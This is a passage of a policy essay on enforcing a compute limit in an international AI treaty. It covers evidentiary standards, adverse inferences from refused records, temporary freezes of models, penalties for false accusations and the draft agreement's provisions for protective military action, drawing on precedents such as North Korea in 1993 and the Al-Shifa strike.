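The same court has also made allowances for a state that can't get the evidence it needs. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and Britain couldn't show who had laid them. The court decided in 1949 that Britain could rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area. It still required that the evidence leave no room for reasonable doubt, and it concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. State A is in a similar position because all the evidence it needs is in B's territory.

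Courts don't attach percentages to these tests, but a treaty about a number can. Suppose that A's compute estimate is within a factor of 1.6 of the truth 95% of the time, the limit is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the council has no other evidence. The estimate must then reach these levels:

| Confidence that the run exceeded the limit | Estimate needed (FLOP) | What it might justify |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 × 10^26 | An inspection or a short freeze |
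| 75% | 3.5 × 10^26 | A longer freeze |
| 95% | 4.5 × 10^26 | A finding of breach |
| 99% | 5.2 × 10^26 | Severe sanctions |

A's best guess of 3.1 × 10^26 implies a probability of about 55% that the model falls under the treaty. That is high enough to send inspectors, who may then narrow the range of estimates, but far too low to rule against B.

A strict standard lets careful cheats exceed the limit somewhat. If B's company used 4 × 10^26 FLOP and A estimated it perfectly, the council could be only about 88% confident and would have to let the company off. Drafters who want nobody to exceed 3 × 10^26 could set the legal limit at 2 × 10^26, where an estimate of 3 × 10^26 would meet the 95% standard. Some honest companies would then have to stay well below a level that everyone considers safe.

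### Refusing to hand over evidence

If B refuses to provide its training log, the council could infer that the log would have hurt B's case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. The WTO's judges considered it in the late 1990s, after Brazil accused Canada of subsidising sales of Canadian regional jets. The panel asked for details of government financing for one airline's purchase. Canada refused because it thought the panel's confidentiality rules were too weak, and the panel drew no adverse inference.

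Brazil appealed. The Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that governments have a duty to answer a panel's questions, and that a panel may draw adverse inferences when they don't. The judges said they might well have drawn such inferences themselves, but they didn't overrule the panel because it had discretion. In a later dispute over American limits on wheat gluten imports, the Appellate Body added that a refusal is an important fact, but that a panel has to weigh it with all the others.

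A refusal is stronger evidence when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose A puts the chance that B's model is covered at 30%, and a guilty state would refuse 80% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 20% of the time, a refusal raises A's estimate to 63%. If half of innocent states would refuse, to protect trade secrets or military work, it rises only to 41%. Better protection for secrets therefore makes refusals more informative. If B may show the log to two approved experts in a secure room and still refuses, secrecy is a much weaker excuse.

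The inference should also be limited to what the missing records would cover. If B won't produce records for 48 days of a 90-day period, the council could presume that the chips trained the disputed model throughout those 48 days. On the earlier assumptions, this would put the model just over the limit. The council shouldn't also presume from the missing records that B has a second model in another city.

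### North Korea in 1993

North Korea told the nuclear agency in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon complex indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite pictures also showed two sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made. A similar discrepancy for an AI model would be a training log that covers only some of the days when the chips were running.

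In February 1993 Blix, then head of the agency, requested a special inspection of the two sites. A special inspection gives the agency access beyond the places it routinely visits. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required three months' notice.

The agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. Under the agency's rules, the board can report a state when inspectors are unable to verify that it has not diverted nuclear material. This was easy to establish because North Korea had refused access, and the board didn't have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb.

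The finding was harder to enforce. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but kept the inspectors away from the two sites. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of its past plutonium production. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon.

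That October, North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the plutonium plant. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two new reactors, and North Korea could postpone full inspections until much of the work on the new reactors was complete. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 in a dispute over uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

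Treating a refusal as a separate breach worked well as a legal rule, and an AI treaty should copy it. If B refused, the inspectors would report that they couldn't verify its compute, and nobody would have to guess what the log contained. The draft AI agreement has a strong version of this rule for declared data centres. If the technical body can't get sufficient assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off. But Scher and colleagues say in their notes that any council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so China or the United States might keep its own chips running.

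The treaty should also prevent B from escaping a dispute by withdrawing from it. B's duties to preserve evidence and admit inspectors could continue for a year after withdrawal if another member had already complained. North Korea would probably have ignored such a rule, but other governments would have had a clearer case for sanctions.

### Freezing the model

Under the 1994 deal, North Korea stopped producing plutonium before anyone had settled how much it had already made. An AI council could likewise freeze B's model first and decide later whether the treaty covers it. If the model is dangerous, a ruling after three months may come too late, because B could already have used it for hacking or to develop a stronger one.

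If A is wrong, the freeze hurts an innocent company. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for three weeks wastes about $100 million at two dollars an hour per chip, roughly what an H100 cost to rent in 2025. The lost time may matter more. A company whose models were improving as fast as the best American ones did on CAISI's scale would miss about 40 points of improvement in three weeks and 170 in three months. A rival government might make a false charge just to cause that delay.

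Let p be the chance that the model is covered, H the harm that a freeze would prevent if it is, and L the loss to B if it isn't. A freeze is worth its cost when

p > L / (L + H)

If leaving a covered model running would do nine times as much harm as freezing one that isn't covered, the council needs only a 10% chance that the model is covered to justify a freeze. If the two harms are equal, it needs a 50% chance. People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction put the harm of leaving a covered model running so high that almost any suspicion justifies a freeze. Those who see a compute threshold as a rough filter that catches many harmless models put that harm much lower. A treaty's members would have to agree on its size when they negotiate the text, because the two states will never agree on it during a dispute.

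The draft AI agreement provides two ways to stop a training run, but neither fits this case well. The technical body can pause a run it is monitoring if the model shows worrying abilities, and a state that discovers a run above the threshold on its own territory must halt it. B's run is undeclared, so nobody is monitoring it, and B denies that it has a run above the threshold.

A narrower freeze would prevent most of the harm at a lower cost. While the dispute lasts, B's company would have to:

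- keep all logs and deposit a sealed copy of the weights
- keep the weights secret and make no other copies
- stop training the model
- stop using it for hacking or AI research.

Customers could keep any version they already used, because the council can still withdraw it later. Publishing the weights would be the worst outcome during a dispute, because no ruling could recall them. Further training could push a legal model over the limit before the experts had finished. For example, three more weeks on 100,000 chips would add about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 2.4 × 10^26.

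Inspectors can check that the chips at a known site are idle, but not that B has stopped using a copy of the model elsewhere. The freeze therefore restrains honest governments more than dishonest ones, which is another reason to keep it short.

Temporary orders can also turn out to have no legal basis. In August 1999 an international tribunal ordered Japan to stop an experimental fishing programme for southern bluefin tuna unless it counted the catch against its quota or got Australia's and New Zealand's consent. A year later, arbitrators found they had no authority over the case and cancelled the order.

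An AI treaty could let a freeze begin automatically with an inspection request and expire after 21 days, the time an expert panel should need for a compute dispute. The accusing state would have to show at least 75% confidence to extend it. If the accused state kept inspectors out or withheld records, the 21-day period would pause until it cooperated. These rules would keep the accused state from gaining anything by stalling and limit a freeze based on a weak accusation to 21 days.

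### False accusations

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* requires members to refrain from unfounded inspection requests, and a state that abuses the procedure may have to pay part of the cost. That might deter a frivolous request about a chemical plant, but in an AI dispute the cost of sending 30 inspectors would be trivial compared with the value of taking up three weeks of a competitor's time. The draft AI agreement has no penalty for abusive requests.

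To deter a false accusation, a penalty F has to exceed the accuser's gain G divided by q, the chance that the council recognises the abuse:

F > G / q

If the delay is worth $100 million to A's companies and the council recognises one abuse in four, the penalty has to exceed $400 million. A rich government might pay even that to stay ahead. Limiting what a false accusation can achieve would be more effective. For example, after one abusive request, A could lose the automatic freeze for two years and need another member to support its next request.

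The treaty should penalise A for abusing its right to request inspections, but not for an honest mistake. If A has to pay whenever inspectors find nothing, governments will stop requesting inspections. States already don't use challenge inspections of chemical sites, even though they face no such penalty. A would abuse the right if it invented evidence, hid evidence in B's favour, or offered nothing new when requesting another inspection of a site that inspectors had just cleared. B could easily prove the last of these, but it would need access to A's intelligence files to prove the other two.

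### Remedies and protective actions

If the council finds a breach, Article XI of the draft AI agreement lets it require more monitoring, restrict B's AI work, make B give up chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. The list doesn't mention deleting the model. The council could perhaps order deletion as a restriction, but nobody could check that B had deleted every copy. Surrendering chips is the easiest remedy to enforce because inspectors can count them, although B could still run the model on a few chips it had kept.

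Protective Actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly announce what it is targeting and when it will stop. Article XII forbids annexation and using a strike as a pretext for changing a government. The article also applies to states outside the agreement.

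A state can attack a data centre without the council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that another state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and it judges that evidence for itself. To inspect the same data centre, it would need "credible information" and the consent of every council member. If A and B are the United States and China, the draft therefore lets B veto an inspection but not an air strike.

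The council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, it can impose the same remedies as for any other breach. But it makes its findings by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could block that finding. The other members, including B, also promise not to retaliate against a measured action that meets the article's conditions. B would be unlikely to keep that promise if it knew that A had bombed an innocent company.

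Governments have attacked on poor evidence before. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, relying heavily on a soil sample taken secretly nearby that it said contained a chemical used to make nerve agent. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, and no public evidence has confirmed that the factory made weapons. In the earlier example of testing a model, 11% of positive results would be wrong even with proof of identity and good access, so if A bombed a site after every positive result, about one strike in nine would hit a company that had obeyed the treaty.

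Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves regardless of any treaty. They think that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and that written conditions may prevent some abuses. These are fair points if most governments already believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. Otherwise, Article XII gives a rival a legal argument for an attack it wants to make for other reasons.

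The legal basis is also doubtful. Article XII relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which the Charter describes as a response to an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Scher and colleagues cite more recent precedents, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. Both campaigns led to inspectors losing access, and in Iraq they didn't return for almost four years.

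Military force also works poorly against a finished model. Bombing can destroy the chips and stop a training run in progress, but B could have sent a copy of the finished weights abroad in half an hour. The drafters could limit military action to training in progress, and permit it only after A has sought an inspection that B had no power to veto and B has refused to allow it. They would then have to remove the consensus rule for inspections, which gives B a veto.
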